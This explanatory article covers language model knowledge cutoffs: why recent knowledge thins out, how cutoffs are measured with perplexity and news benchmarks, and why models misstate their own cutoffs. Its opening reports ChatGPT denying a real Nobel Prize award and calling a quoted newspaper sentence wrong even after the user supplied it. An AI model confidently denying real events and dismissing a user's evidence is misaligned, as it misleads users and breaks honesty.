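# Knowledge cutoffs in language models: whether models can report their own, and why they miss or deny recent events

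## What a knowledge cutoff is

A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a language model's training text ends. Language models, the systems inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about the world from a very large body of text that a developer collects before release. People then use the model for months or years. Unless someone supplies newer information, the model answers questions about the present using text from before the cutoff.

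*Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (2026), by the philosopher Brian D. Earp, gives an example. On 6 January 2026, Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize. The Norwegian Nobel Committee had announced the award in October 2025, and newspapers around the world had reported it. ChatGPT answered that Machado had never received the prize and that Earp was probably thinking of the European Parliament's 2024 Sakharov Prize. When Earp pasted in a *New York Times* sentence that mentioned the Nobel, ChatGPT called the sentence "factually wrong" and recommended a correction.

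Machado did win the Sakharov Prize, shared with Edmundo González Urrutia, so the model had a correct older fact but lacked the newer one. The missing fact explains only part of the exchange, because a model with no information about an event can state that it has none. ChatGPT instead asserted that a real event had not happened, which is a *denial*, and maintained it after Earp supplied evidence.

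### From text to assistant

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. The first, pre-training, begins with collecting text. For its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated as sources. A program named ClaudeBot gathers the web pages. Anthropic then filters the collection and removes duplicates.

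The model learns to predict this text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and x_t for the token that actually came next. The lower the probability the model assigned to that token, the more the token adds to the sum. A model learns facts about Venezuela because they help it predict text about Venezuela. The formula has no term for the date a passage was written or collected, so dates affect training only where they appear in the text.

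After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In post-training, developers train it further to respond the way they want an assistant to, typically using example conversations and ratings of its answers. This changes how the model answers more than which facts it has learned, but it can also teach the model specific statements, including one about its own cutoff.

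After that, the parameters don't change. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) note in *Dated Data* that someone edits Wikipedia about every two seconds, but retraining a large model often enough to keep up would cost too much.

A model can still get newer information from the text it reads before it answers. Part of that text is the system prompt, which the developer or operator places before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply up-to-date information, such as the company's current products or, in another version of the page, the current date. A system prompt can also include news. In June 2026, just after the training data for Claude Opus 5 ended, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, for almost three weeks. The Opus 5 prompt, which appears in English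 in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), describes the suspension and adds that Claude knows about these events "only from this notice". With neither the notice nor web search, Opus 5 would have no information about the suspension.

Web search works the same way. Software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the parameters do not change. This helps only when a search is run and finds the right pages. The Columbia Journalism Review has cautioned that chatbots that can answer questions about the news are not necessarily optimised for the job.

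How much of this a model receives depends on how people access it. Anthropic's updates to its system prompts do not apply to the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. If a developer using the API leaves the date out of the prompt, the model has to guess it.

### Why a model cannot look up its own cutoff

Developers know when their training data ends because they keep records of what they collected and when. The model's parameters contain no list of the training documents or their dates.

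The order of training offers little help in working out a model's cutoff, since developers usually mix text from different years, and the last passage in training may be a decade old. The date a text was collected is also a poor guide to its age. Cheng and colleagues found a good deal of old material in new releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The training text can't contain the answer either, because an author writing in December 2025 could mention the cutoffs of existing models but could not know where the data for Claude Fable 5 would end.

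A model can therefore infer its cutoff date from what it learned, as a reader might judge the age of an undated encyclopedia by the latest events in it, or repeat a date it was given in post-training or in the system prompt. In the Claude apps, Claude Fable 5 gets its cutoff date from the system prompt. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) includes the English text of that prompt, which puts the cutoff at the end of January 2026 and has a slot that software fills with the current date and time. If Fable 5 then gives the right cutoff, that shows it used the date in its prompt, but only a test without the prompt can show whether it could have worked out the date unaided.

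### The dates that people confuse

People use "cutoff" for several different dates, and often mix these up with the release date as well.

| Term | Meaning | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training data cutoff | The latest date of the text in a model's training | The developer's records |
| Published cutoff | The cutoff date that the developer announces | The developer's documentation |
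| Reliable knowledge cutoff | Anthropic's term for the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable | Anthropic's documentation |
| Measured cutoff | The date after which a model's accuracy on dated questions drops sharply | Tests of the model |
| Effective cutoff | For one source, such as Wikipedia, the date of the version that the model's knowledge matches best | Tests of the model against dated versions of the source |
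| Self-reported cutoff | The date a model gives when someone asks when its training data ends | The model's answer |
| Release date | The day on which the developer makes the model available | The developer's announcement |
| Today's date | The day on which someone is using the model | The calendar |

A company can publish two cutoffs for the same model. A model comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists its training data as running up to July 2025. These dates are compatible because the training data includes some text from the five months in between, but Anthropic doesn't vouch as strongly for the model's knowledge of that period. Someone who looks up the model's cutoff may find only one of the dates and not realize there is another.

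Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's specification page, gives January 2026 for both dates. This does not mean that the model knows everything up to January 2026 equally well. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes a model's knowledge as "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche".

A model's effective cutoff can also differ from one source to the next. Cheng and colleagues, who introduced the term, imagine a person who asks a model for tax advice. The developer advertises a cutoff of 2023, but the model's knowledge of the tax code matches the 2022 version. The person gets outdated advice and can't tell that from the published cutoff.

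A model's release date is a poor guide to its cutoff, because the training data always ends some time before release and the delay varies. Claude Fable 5 has data to January 2026 and came out a little over four months after the end of that month. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, has data to June 2026 and came out on 1 September, about two months after its data ends. Sources can also disagree about the release date. Anthropic gives 9 June 2026 for Fable 5, but Box, a company that offers the model to its own customers, gives 1 July, the day Anthropic restored access after the suspension.

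### The timeline of Claude Fable 5

The time between a model's training data cutoff and the moment someone uses it is the *deployment gap*. It is the stretch of history that the model's training does not cover, and it grows by a day every day. For Claude Fable 5 the relevant dates are public:

| Event | Date | Deployment gap, counted from the start of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data cutoff | January 2026 | 0 |
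| Release | 9 June 2026 | About 5 months |
| Earliest retirement | 9 June 2027 | About 17 months |

Suppose that people used the model equally on every day between release and earliest retirement. The average gap would then lie halfway between the shortest and the longest:

$$\frac{5 + 17}{2} = 11 \text{ months}$$

Anthropic publishes the month of the cutoff but not the day, so the result can shift a little. The system prompt for Fable 5 puts the cutoff at the end of January. Counting from then, the gap ranges from about 4 to 16 months and averages about 10. On either count, the typical user is asking a model whose information is most of a year old. About 44% of the use would fall in 2027, and the model has no training text from that year.

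Real use will not be spread so evenly. The June 2026 suspension removed almost three weeks from the start of the period, when the gap was shortest, but leaving those days out raises the average gap by only about nine days. The release of newer models probably has a larger effect and lowers the average, because users switch to them. If everyone had moved to Fable 5.1 on the day of its release, nobody would have used Fable 5 with a gap of more than about 8 months. But software that calls a particular model by name keeps using it until somebody changes the code.

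The end of the period is uncertain too, since 9 June 2027 is only the earliest date on which Anthropic may retire the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 15 October 2026 as the equivalent date for Claude Haiku 4.5, but still listed that model as active in early December, when its gap had reached about 17 months. Claude Opus 3's training data ended in August 2023 and Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, so its gap was more than two years by the end. For a model like Fable 5, 11 months is therefore a reasonable central figure for the gap, though it can be much longer.

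### Three questions to put to a model

A user who wants to know how current a model is can ask it when its training data ends, what year it is, or whether a particular event happened. The end date of the data depends on how the developer built the model. The current year depends on when the model is being used, so the model cannot learn it from training text. The training text may or may not cover a particular event, and if it doesn't, the model also has to infer what the absence means.

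So a model with today's date in its prompt can name the correct year and, in the same conversation, deny something that happened six months earlier. Without that date, it may state its cutoff correctly but assume the cutoff year is the current year. A model can also report a cutoff that is a year too early and still answer correctly about events from the following year.

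## Why knowledge thins out before the training data ends

Claude Fable 5's training text runs to the end of January 2026, so it could include less than four months of writing about the October 2025 announcement of María Corina Machado's Nobel Prize. It could include almost sixteen months of writing about the previous year's prize, from the first news reports to later profiles, interviews, encyclopedia revisions and passing mentions in articles on other subjects. Both announcements came before the cutoff, but the model had many more chances to learn about the earlier one.

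Before a model can learn a fact, somebody has to write about it, a crawler has to fetch the page while the developer is still collecting, and the page has to survive filtering and the removal of duplicates. An older event has had more time to be written about and crawled. Whatever text gets through then competes with older text on the same subject. Suppose that 100 training sentences begin "The prime minister is", that 95 of them name the former prime minister, and that 5 name the new one. If the model gives the new name a probability of p and the old name the rest, these sentences add the following to the sum that training minimises:

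$$-95\log(1-p) - 5\log p$$

This is smallest at p = 0.05. A perfectly trained model would therefore give the new name a probability of 5%, even though the newer sentences were in its training data and were correct. Real sentences usually have other text around them, such as a date, that helps a model tell the two periods apart, so the effect is weaker in practice. But the proportion of old text still matters, and it is high in web data.

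### Matching a model to dated versions of a page

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues worked out a way to date a model's version of a source without seeing the training data. They took documents that exist in many dated versions and checked which version a model predicts best. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a passage. It takes the sum from the training formula, divides it by the number of tokens N, and raises e to the result:

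$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, and at one in twenty it is 20. Text that closely resembles the training data has low perplexity. So a model trained several times on the 2020 version of Wikipedia's page on Liverpool should have a lower perplexity on that version than on one that an editor partly rewrote in 2022.

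The Wikipedia test used about 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages, each as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For a source that grows without changing its old items, the researchers used *New York Times* articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. They scored the first 512 tokens of each Wikipedia version and the first 256 of each news article. After dropping the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores for each month, they averaged the rest to get a monthly perplexity P_m, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

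$$r_m = \frac{P_m - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

The month in which r_m reaches 0 is the model's effective cutoff for that source. Rescaling makes different models' curves comparable, but it hides how sharply each model distinguishes the versions, because all the curves end up the same height. Many of the minima were broad, and Cheng and colleagues advise treating an effective cutoff as a range of dates.

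They tested eight models and model families whose developers had released or described the training data. The news articles gave the expected answer. For models trained on the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web crawls end. Wikipedia gave the expected answer only for the Pile models:

| Model | Wikipedia copy that the developers included | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Gap |
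|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J (trained on the Pile) | March 2020 | March 2020 | None |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 | At least 20 months |
| OLMo | Early 2023 | Early 2020 | About 3 years |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 | Almost 4 years |
| Falcon RW | None, but web crawls to February 2023 | About January 2020 | About 3 years |

The gaps are larger still for some newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to five models with training data up to December 2023. The best match ranged from September 2018 for OLMo 2 7B to November 2020 for Llama 3.2 1B. On average, the best match fell about four and a half years before the data ended.

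Van Adrichem and colleagues count these gaps as errors because they wanted to estimate when training data ends. The method does badly at that, while their own estimate from verb tenses comes within about ten months on average. But the method was meant to date a model's copy of one source, and for that purpose the gap is a finding rather than an error. The finding applies more to the wording at the top of much-edited Wikipedia pages than to facts. A model may predict the 2019 wording of a politician's page best and still have learned from news articles that the politician resigned in 2022. An effective cutoff of 2019 therefore means that older text outweighs newer text in what the model learned from that source, not that the model knows nothing later.

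### Old text in new crawls

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens from the open training sets and searched them for text resembling their Wikipedia pages. They matched each hit to the most similar monthly version and discarded it if the two differed in more than about a fifth of their characters.

The study found that a 2023 Common Crawl release contains versions of Wikipedia text going back to 2016. Many websites copy Wikipedia pages and never update them, so a crawler that visits such a site in 2023 collects the old wording. The developers of Falcon RW left out every page from Wikipedia's own site, yet their data still contained Wikipedia text from other sites. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, although the developers had added a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The largest share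 dated from around mid-2019, the period when the model's perplexity was lowest.

Adding newer crawls therefore brings in more old text along with the new, but it still helps somewhat. LLaMA used five crawls from 2017 to 2020, RedPajama used five from 2019 to 2023, and OLMo used twenty. OLMo had the latest effective cutoff of the three.

This part of the study depended on open data. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes the work in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025). In it, Marc Marone, one of the researchers, says that for models with private training data, the team "can't verify our findings like we could for Olmo". For two such models, Llama 2 and Mistral, the best-matching Wikipedia version was also much older than the model. Google's Gemma matched text from about 2021, closer to its release.

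### Near-copies that duplicate removal misses

Developers remove duplicates partly so that a page copied a thousand times does not count a thousand times in training. Stale copies would do less harm if this worked perfectly, but Cheng and colleagues found several ways in which it fails. Falcon RW's data contained two versions of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that were identical except that one's footnote numbers were higher by one. The developers of C4, a cleaned-up Common Crawl release from April 2019, had deleted repeated runs of three sentences, but two copies of the article on the actress Natalie Portman survived, apparently because their line breaks differed. RedPajama's crawl data contained ten identical copies of the article on the actor Adam Sandler.

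A stricter filter would catch more of these, but it could also delete the wrong copy. When an editor updates a page by changing one name and one date, the new version is a near-copy of the old one. In *TiC-LM*, a study of how to keep models current, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) removed near-copies only within each month's crawl. One reason they give is that removing them across months may discard pages in which only a few key facts have changed.

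Repeated copies can also favour newer text, as they did in the Pile. Its makers included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and the models trained on it match that month sharply. A second set of Pythia models was trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats. Their curve had no sharp minimum, and their best match moved to an earlier date because the older copies from web crawls counted for more. A developer who wants a model to match the newest version of a source can deliberately repeat that version in the training data, as the Pile's makers did.

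### Text that nobody has written yet

Even a perfect crawl, with a single current copy of each page, would leave the last months thin, because most of what people will write about a recent event does not exist yet. Court cases lead to appeals, elections lead to memoirs, and a scientific result first turns up in a textbook years later. As an illustration, suppose that the share of an event's eventual text that exists t months after the event is

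$$S(t) = 1 - e^{-t/12}$$

For a model with training data to the end of January 2026, this gives:

| Date of the event | Months of writing before the cutoff | Share of eventual text |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 1 | 8% |
| End of July 2025 | 6 | 39% |
| End of January 2025 | 12 | 63% |
| End of January 2024 | 24 | 86% |

Averaged over all the events of the final year, the share is

$$\frac{1}{12}\int_0^{12}\left(1 - e^{-t/12}\right)dt = e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

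These percentages come from an assumed curve, and they depend heavily on the 12 in the exponent. With a 3 in its place, 86% of the text would exist after six months, and with a 36, only 15%.

Some measurements suggest that the delay is long. Li and colleagues trained models on 114 Common Crawl releases in order, from May 2013 to July 2024, and tested them during training on names in dated Wikipedia text. A model often predicted a given month's names best only after it had trained on crawls from years later, even when the training never returned to older crawls. So later crawls kept supplying information about the earlier month. Li and colleagues suggest that Common Crawl's copies of Wikipedia may also lag behind Wikipedia itself, in which case some of the delay comes from crawling instead of writing. The later versions of each model had also trained more in total, which may account for part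 of the improvement.

Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often the word "In" followed by a year appears in the pre-training data for OLMo 2. That data runs to 2023, but the most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second. On the illustrative curve, events from three years before the cutoff already have 95% of their eventual text. If every year eventually attracted about the same amount of writing, the counts should be almost level up to about 2020. A peak more than a decade before the cutoff suggests that writing about a year builds up much more slowly than the curve assumes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some years are more eventful than others and the developers' choice of sources also affects the counts.

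The curve is also too smooth. A large part of the text ever written about an election result may appear within a week, while an obscure discovery may go unmentioned outside specialist journals for years. People also write about scheduled events in advance. Training data that ends in 2023 could include a good deal about the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, but no results. This advance coverage could even mislead a model, because all of it describes the event as still to come.

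### Repetition and model size

What matters for recall is probably the number of times a fact appears, more than the share of its eventual text. Cheng and colleagues point to earlier work showing that models memorise documents better when the training data contains more copies. Suppose, as a second illustration, that a model learns a fact once it has met it k times, and that the fact will eventually appear N times. On the same curve, the event has to precede the cutoff by

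$$t = -12\,\ln\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) \text{ months}$$

| Eventual number of mentions | Time needed if the model must meet the fact 20 times | Time needed if 10 times are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About a week | About 4 days |
| 50 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 25 | 19 months | 6 months |
| 15 | Never | 13 months |

There is no real threshold of 20 or 10, but any similar rule would produce the same pattern. A model can know about a famous event from the last weeks before its cutoff and know nothing about a minor one from a year earlier, so no single date describes where its knowledge ends.

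Coverage also varies by place. *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of how well models recall notable events, draws its questions from Wikipedia's yearly pages for each country. For 2015 to 2025, those pages list many times more events for the United States and the United Kingdom than for the average country, and most African countries are in the groups with the fewest. If the rest of the web is similarly uneven, a model's knowledge of Malawi would thin out at an earlier date than its knowledge of Britain. A test built mostly from American news would then make the model look more current than it is for many users.

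A larger model might need fewer repetitions, which would move it from the middle column of the table towards the right-hand one. The evidence for this is indirect. In experiments by Li and colleagues, models with 1 billion parameters forgot more of the older crawls than models with 3 billion. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) is less optimistic, arguing that as models and their training data grow, interference between facts becomes harder to manage, and rare facts are the most vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia models of 460 million to 12 billion parameters and LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion, and found that size had no effect on the effective cutoff. The smaller models had bumpier curves with the same minimum. This is expected, because all the models in a family are trained on the same text, and a larger model will reproduce that text's balance of old and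 new material. None of these experiments tested models of different sizes on facts from the last months before a cutoff, so how much size helps with those facts remains an open question.

### How accuracy changes with the date of an event

If old text and delayed coverage have the effect described above, a model should start to do worse on questions about a time well before its cutoff, and Llama 2 did. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed roughly five or more times since 2000, such as who holds a certain title. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

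Part of that lag arose because the model gave older answers by default, as in the prime minister example, even though its parameters already held much of the newer information. Zhao and colleagues trained the model further on questions with answers that were correct for 2022, choosing questions that it already had some chance of getting right. On other questions, which did not mention a date, its score against the 2022 answers improved by up to 62%. Some lag remained, as the retrained models still did better when the target year was 2021 than when it was 2022. Zhao and colleagues note that Llama 2's training data covered only part of 2022, and they suspect that the data also covers recent years less heavily than earlier ones.

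*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models trained only on text from before a historical date, using descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models' prediction error begins to rise shortly before the cutoff and reaches a higher level after it. This is the clearest sign of thinning before a cutoff, and these models could not have learned about their final years from decades of later web pages. A modern comparison model, Llama 3.1 8B, shows no such rise and does slightly better on recent periods. But the test set averages about seven events a year, so it is poorly suited to detecting a decline over a modern model's last few months.

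Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, isolated the effect of time by training a separate small model on each year of web crawls. They then tested every model on every year. If L(s,t) is the average prediction error on year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of the mismatch is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

Subtracting L(t,t), the error of a model trained on the test year itself, allows for some years' text being harder to predict. In all three web collections, the difference rose smoothly as the training and test years moved apart, and it rose faster when the test year came after the training year. So prediction gets worse gradually even beyond the cutoff. The years are when pages were crawled, and since new crawls contain so much old text, the differences between years of writing are probably larger than the experiment could show.

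However, accuracy is not always lower for newer material. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both did worse on newer papers when predicting scientific citations, but better on newer articles when answering questions about the news. The news questions stop in 2020, well before a 2026 model's knowledge would start to thin out. More of the web dates from recent years, so a model may be more accurate about 2018 than about 2008, and still be less accurate about the last year of its training data than about either.

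Tasks that depend less on recall may show no decline. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests models on puzzles that people posted online. Six of nine models scored higher on puzzles posted between 2021 and April 2026 than on older ones, though the newer group had only 36 puzzles. In a larger run, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 53% of puzzles from 2020 or earlier, 43% of those from 2021 to 2024 and 47% of those from 2025. A model can solve a new puzzle by reasoning, which wouldn't tell it who won last month's election.

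*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff. Developers may apply the date only to pre-training, and the user ratings they collect later for post-training can contain a small amount of newer information. A model's knowledge may also decline in steps, since some models tested in *LLMLagBench* (2025) show more than one drop in accuracy.

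### Why a model would place its cutoff too early

Suppose a model had to work out its cutoff from its own knowledge, and chose the month after which that knowledge becomes noticeably thinner. The choice would come out too early. On the illustrative curve, an event has half of its eventual text after

$$12\ln 2 \approx 8.3 \text{ months}$$

so a model that put its cutoff where coverage falls to half the usual level would be about eight months early. If it stopped where coverage falls to 80%, it would be about nineteen months early.

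An experiment by Van Adrichem and colleagues supports one part of this argument. They asked models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the Winter Olympics or the US presidency, and worked out which year each answer implied. For example, a model that names PyeongChang as the latest Winter Olympics host is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. The OLMo 2 base models, which had only been pre-trained, had data up to 2023. They gave the answer that was current in 2023 to 4% of the prompts, and an answer that had been correct in an earlier year to 81%. The rest of their answers were not correct for any year. After the first step of post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts, and the answers they did give implied years closer to the cutoff.

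So the facts a model produces do point to a date that is too early, at least in these small models. But the researchers inferred that date themselves and never asked the models to reason about themselves. Models may arrive at their self-reported cutoffs in the same way, but this has not been demonstrated. A model might instead repeat a date it picked up in training, which could be wrong for other reasons.

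A model that had learned how coverage builds up could correct for this by moving its estimate later. If its knowledge seemed to fall to half the usual level around May 2025, the illustrative curve would put the end of its training data around January 2026.

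## How stated cutoffs compare with measured ones

Models usually give a cutoff that is too early. The best evidence comes from *LLMLagBench*, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Lodz released in November 2025. It compares the cutoff a model gives when asked with the developer's published cutoff and with a date found by testing the model on old news. The benchmark lists a published cutoff for 23 of its 35 models. Of those 23, six gave the published date exactly, 17 gave an earlier one, and more than half were early by at least nine months. None gave a later date, unless the benchmark lists the wrong published date for Kimi K2.

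### Dating a model with old news

The researchers took about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. The stories they selected had appeared in ten outlets on average. They then used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to draft about 8,400 questions from articles by 11 British and American news organisations.

Many of the draft questions were useless for estimating a model's cutoff. One asked for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which falls on 5 May every year. Another was based on an April 2022 article but asked who had won the previous year's Grand National. The researchers checked every draft by hand and kept 1,713 questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. A typical question of this kind is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The final set has about seven questions per week.

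The researchers asked every model all the questions and told it to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it did not know. DeepSeek-V3 compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 2 points for a full match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for none. The researchers checked this grading against two human raters on 500 questions. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 with one rater and 0.83 with the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate pass, DeepSeek-V3 marked refusals and evasive answers.

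To find the dates at which a model's scores drop, the researchers used an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). It cuts the sequence of scores into segments and looks for the cuts that give the lowest total cost. With squared error, a common choice for finding shifts in an average, the cost is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\ \sum_{i \in \text{segment } j} (s_i - \bar{s}_j)^2 + \beta m$$

Here s_i is the score on question i, s̄_j is the average score in segment j, m is the number of cuts, and β is a penalty for each cut. Without the penalty, the cheapest solution would be a cut at every change in score. Cutting one segment into parts with n₁ and n₂ questions, whose averages differ by d, reduces the squared error by

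$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\, d^2$$

and the cut is worthwhile only if this is more than β. So a modest difference that lasts for two years can outweigh a large one that lasts for a month. The segments are also flat, which means that a gradual decline shows up as one or more sudden steps.

CutoffBench, an existing benchmark, is simpler. It tests models on sports results and financial data, marks each answer right or wrong, and looks for a single threshold. This is easy to automate and keep up to date, but a single threshold cannot describe a model whose knowledge declines in two stages, and a model may know more about recent news than recent sport. Both benchmarks need only a model's answers, so they can test models available only through a company's servers. The perplexity method for finding effective cutoffs would need access to those models' probabilities.

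### The three dates side by side

The table gives the results for ten of the models. Where PELT found more than one drop, the measured cutoff is the last one. Negative numbers mean the model gave a date that was too early.

| Model | Published cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured cutoff | Self-reported minus published (months) | Self-reported minus measured (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
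| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | −34 | −24 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | September 2023 | −24 | −23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 | −19 | −18 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | January 2025 | −13 | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 | −9 | −8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 | −9 | −6 |
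| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 | −6 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 | 0 | +3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | March 2024 | 0 | +5 |

The model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025, made the largest error, giving a cutoff almost three years too early. The paper gives two self-reported cutoffs for xAI's Grok 4, October 2023 in its table and November 2023 in its text, so the error is either 13 or 12 months.

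These figures are less exact than they look. Claude 3 Opus gave only a year, 2021, and Gemini 2.0 Flash has two entries, September 2021 and 2023. The paper does not report the question's wording or how many times the researchers asked it, so some entries may come from a single answer that would have been different on another try.

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave April 2025 as its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* lists its published cutoff as July 2025, but took that date from another company's website. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a guide for search marketers, lists December 2024 for the versions of Kimi K2 released in July and September 2025. December 2024 is more plausible than July 2025, because a model released in July 2025 could hardly have been trained on data from that whole month, and because Kimi K2's scores drop in January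 2025. If that date is right, the cutoff Kimi K2 gave was four months too late, and it is the only one of the 23 models that gave a cutoff later than its actual one.

Published cutoffs match the measurements much better than self-reported ones do. Across the 23 models, the median gap between the published cutoff and the last drop in scores is three months, compared with six or seven for the self-reported cutoff. For 17 of the models, the published date is later than the last drop, as expected if knowledge becomes sparser before the training data ends.

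For the same reason, a self-reported date can be earlier than the end of a model's training data and still later than the point where its answers become less accurate. At least nine models gave a date later than the last drop in their scores. Llama 3.1 8B gave December 2023, which agrees with Meta's documentation, but its scores fell in March 2023. A user who relied on it for events later that year would get poor answers.

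Models more often state a cutoff that is too early, as monthly scores on the public *LLMLagBench* leaderboard show. Grok 4 averaged 1.52 out of 2 on events of 2024, all of which came after its stated cutoff, compared with 1.68 on events of 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.21 on events of November 2024, seven months after its stated cutoff, which was slightly above its average of 1.18 for 2021. gpt-oss-120b, which stated a cutoff of September 2021, scored slightly higher on events of 2022 than on those of 2021. A user who trusted these stated cutoffs would discard a lot of correct information about later events.

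Models also don't reliably act on the cutoff they state. If gpt-oss-120b did, it would decline nearly every question about 2024 and 2025. In the benchmark, it declined only 32% of the questions about events after September 2023, and most of its answers to the rest were wrong.

### A drop that 13 models share

These comparisons depend on the measured cutoffs being roughly right, and one pattern in them looks suspicious. PELT found a drop in February 2023 for 13 of the 35 models. Those 13 models come from nine developers: AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Yet the drops fall on three dates, a week apart, with seven on 26 February.

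The Lodz researchers suggest that such early drops come from stages of training. In their account, Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on data up to early 2023 and later added a more selective set of newer text. They conclude that the published cutoff of January 2025 may not reflect a decline that began almost two years earlier. This is a reasonable guess about one model, but nine companies are unlikely to have independently ended a stage of training in the same fortnight.

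Part of the pattern probably comes from the questions, since there are only about 30 a month and a few obscure ones can lower every model's score. Scores for March 2023 are low even among models for which PELT found no drop that February. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 1.46 in February to 0.68 in March and was back at 1.36 by May. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 1.71 to 1.11 and recovered to 1.54. Nearly every model also dipped in August 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.79 that month, compared with 1.34 in July and 1.39 in September.

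But scores should recover fully after a hard month, and for many models they did not. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.31 on events of 2022, 1.03 on 2023 and 0.88 on 2024. The formula for a cut shows why PELT detects this decline but not August 2021. A cut at February 2023 separates segments of roughly 760 and 650 questions whose average scores differ by 0.32 points, which reduces the squared error by about 36. Separating August 2021 from its neighbours would take two cuts and reduce the error by only about 7.

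The later questions were also no harder for GPT-5, which averaged 1.77 on 2022 and 1.76 on 2023, or for Gemini 3 Pro, which went from 1.78 to 1.80. The later questions may concern events with less coverage, which the strongest models learned from a few mentions and weaker models did not.

The usual thinning of training data before a cutoff is a poor explanation for the February 2023 drop, because it would produce a drop at a different date for each model. Llama 3.3 70B's last drop came seven months after February 2023, and Kimi K2's came 23 months after it. Shared training data would fit better. Many developers use public collections of web text, and the crawls behind one of them, Falcon RW, end in February 2023. This is speculation, because nobody has shown that these nine developers used that collection or another with the same end date.

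A drop in February 2023 is weak evidence of how a developer trained a particular model. The last drop is better evidence because its date varies from model to model and is usually close to the published cutoff. PELT found only the February 2023 drop for Amazon's Nova Lite, so that model's measured cutoff is less reliable than the others.

### When a refusal looks like ignorance

A model that declines to answer scores 0, whether or not it knows the answer. The researchers tracked refusals for this reason, and the figures change the meaning of some drops. If refusals score nothing, the average score on the questions that a model did answer is

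$$\bar{s}_{\text{answered}} = \frac{\bar{s}}{1 - r}$$

where s̄ is the average over all questions and r is the share that the model refused. For Claude Sonnet 4 this gives:

| Period of the events | Average score | Refused | Average on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 1.02 |

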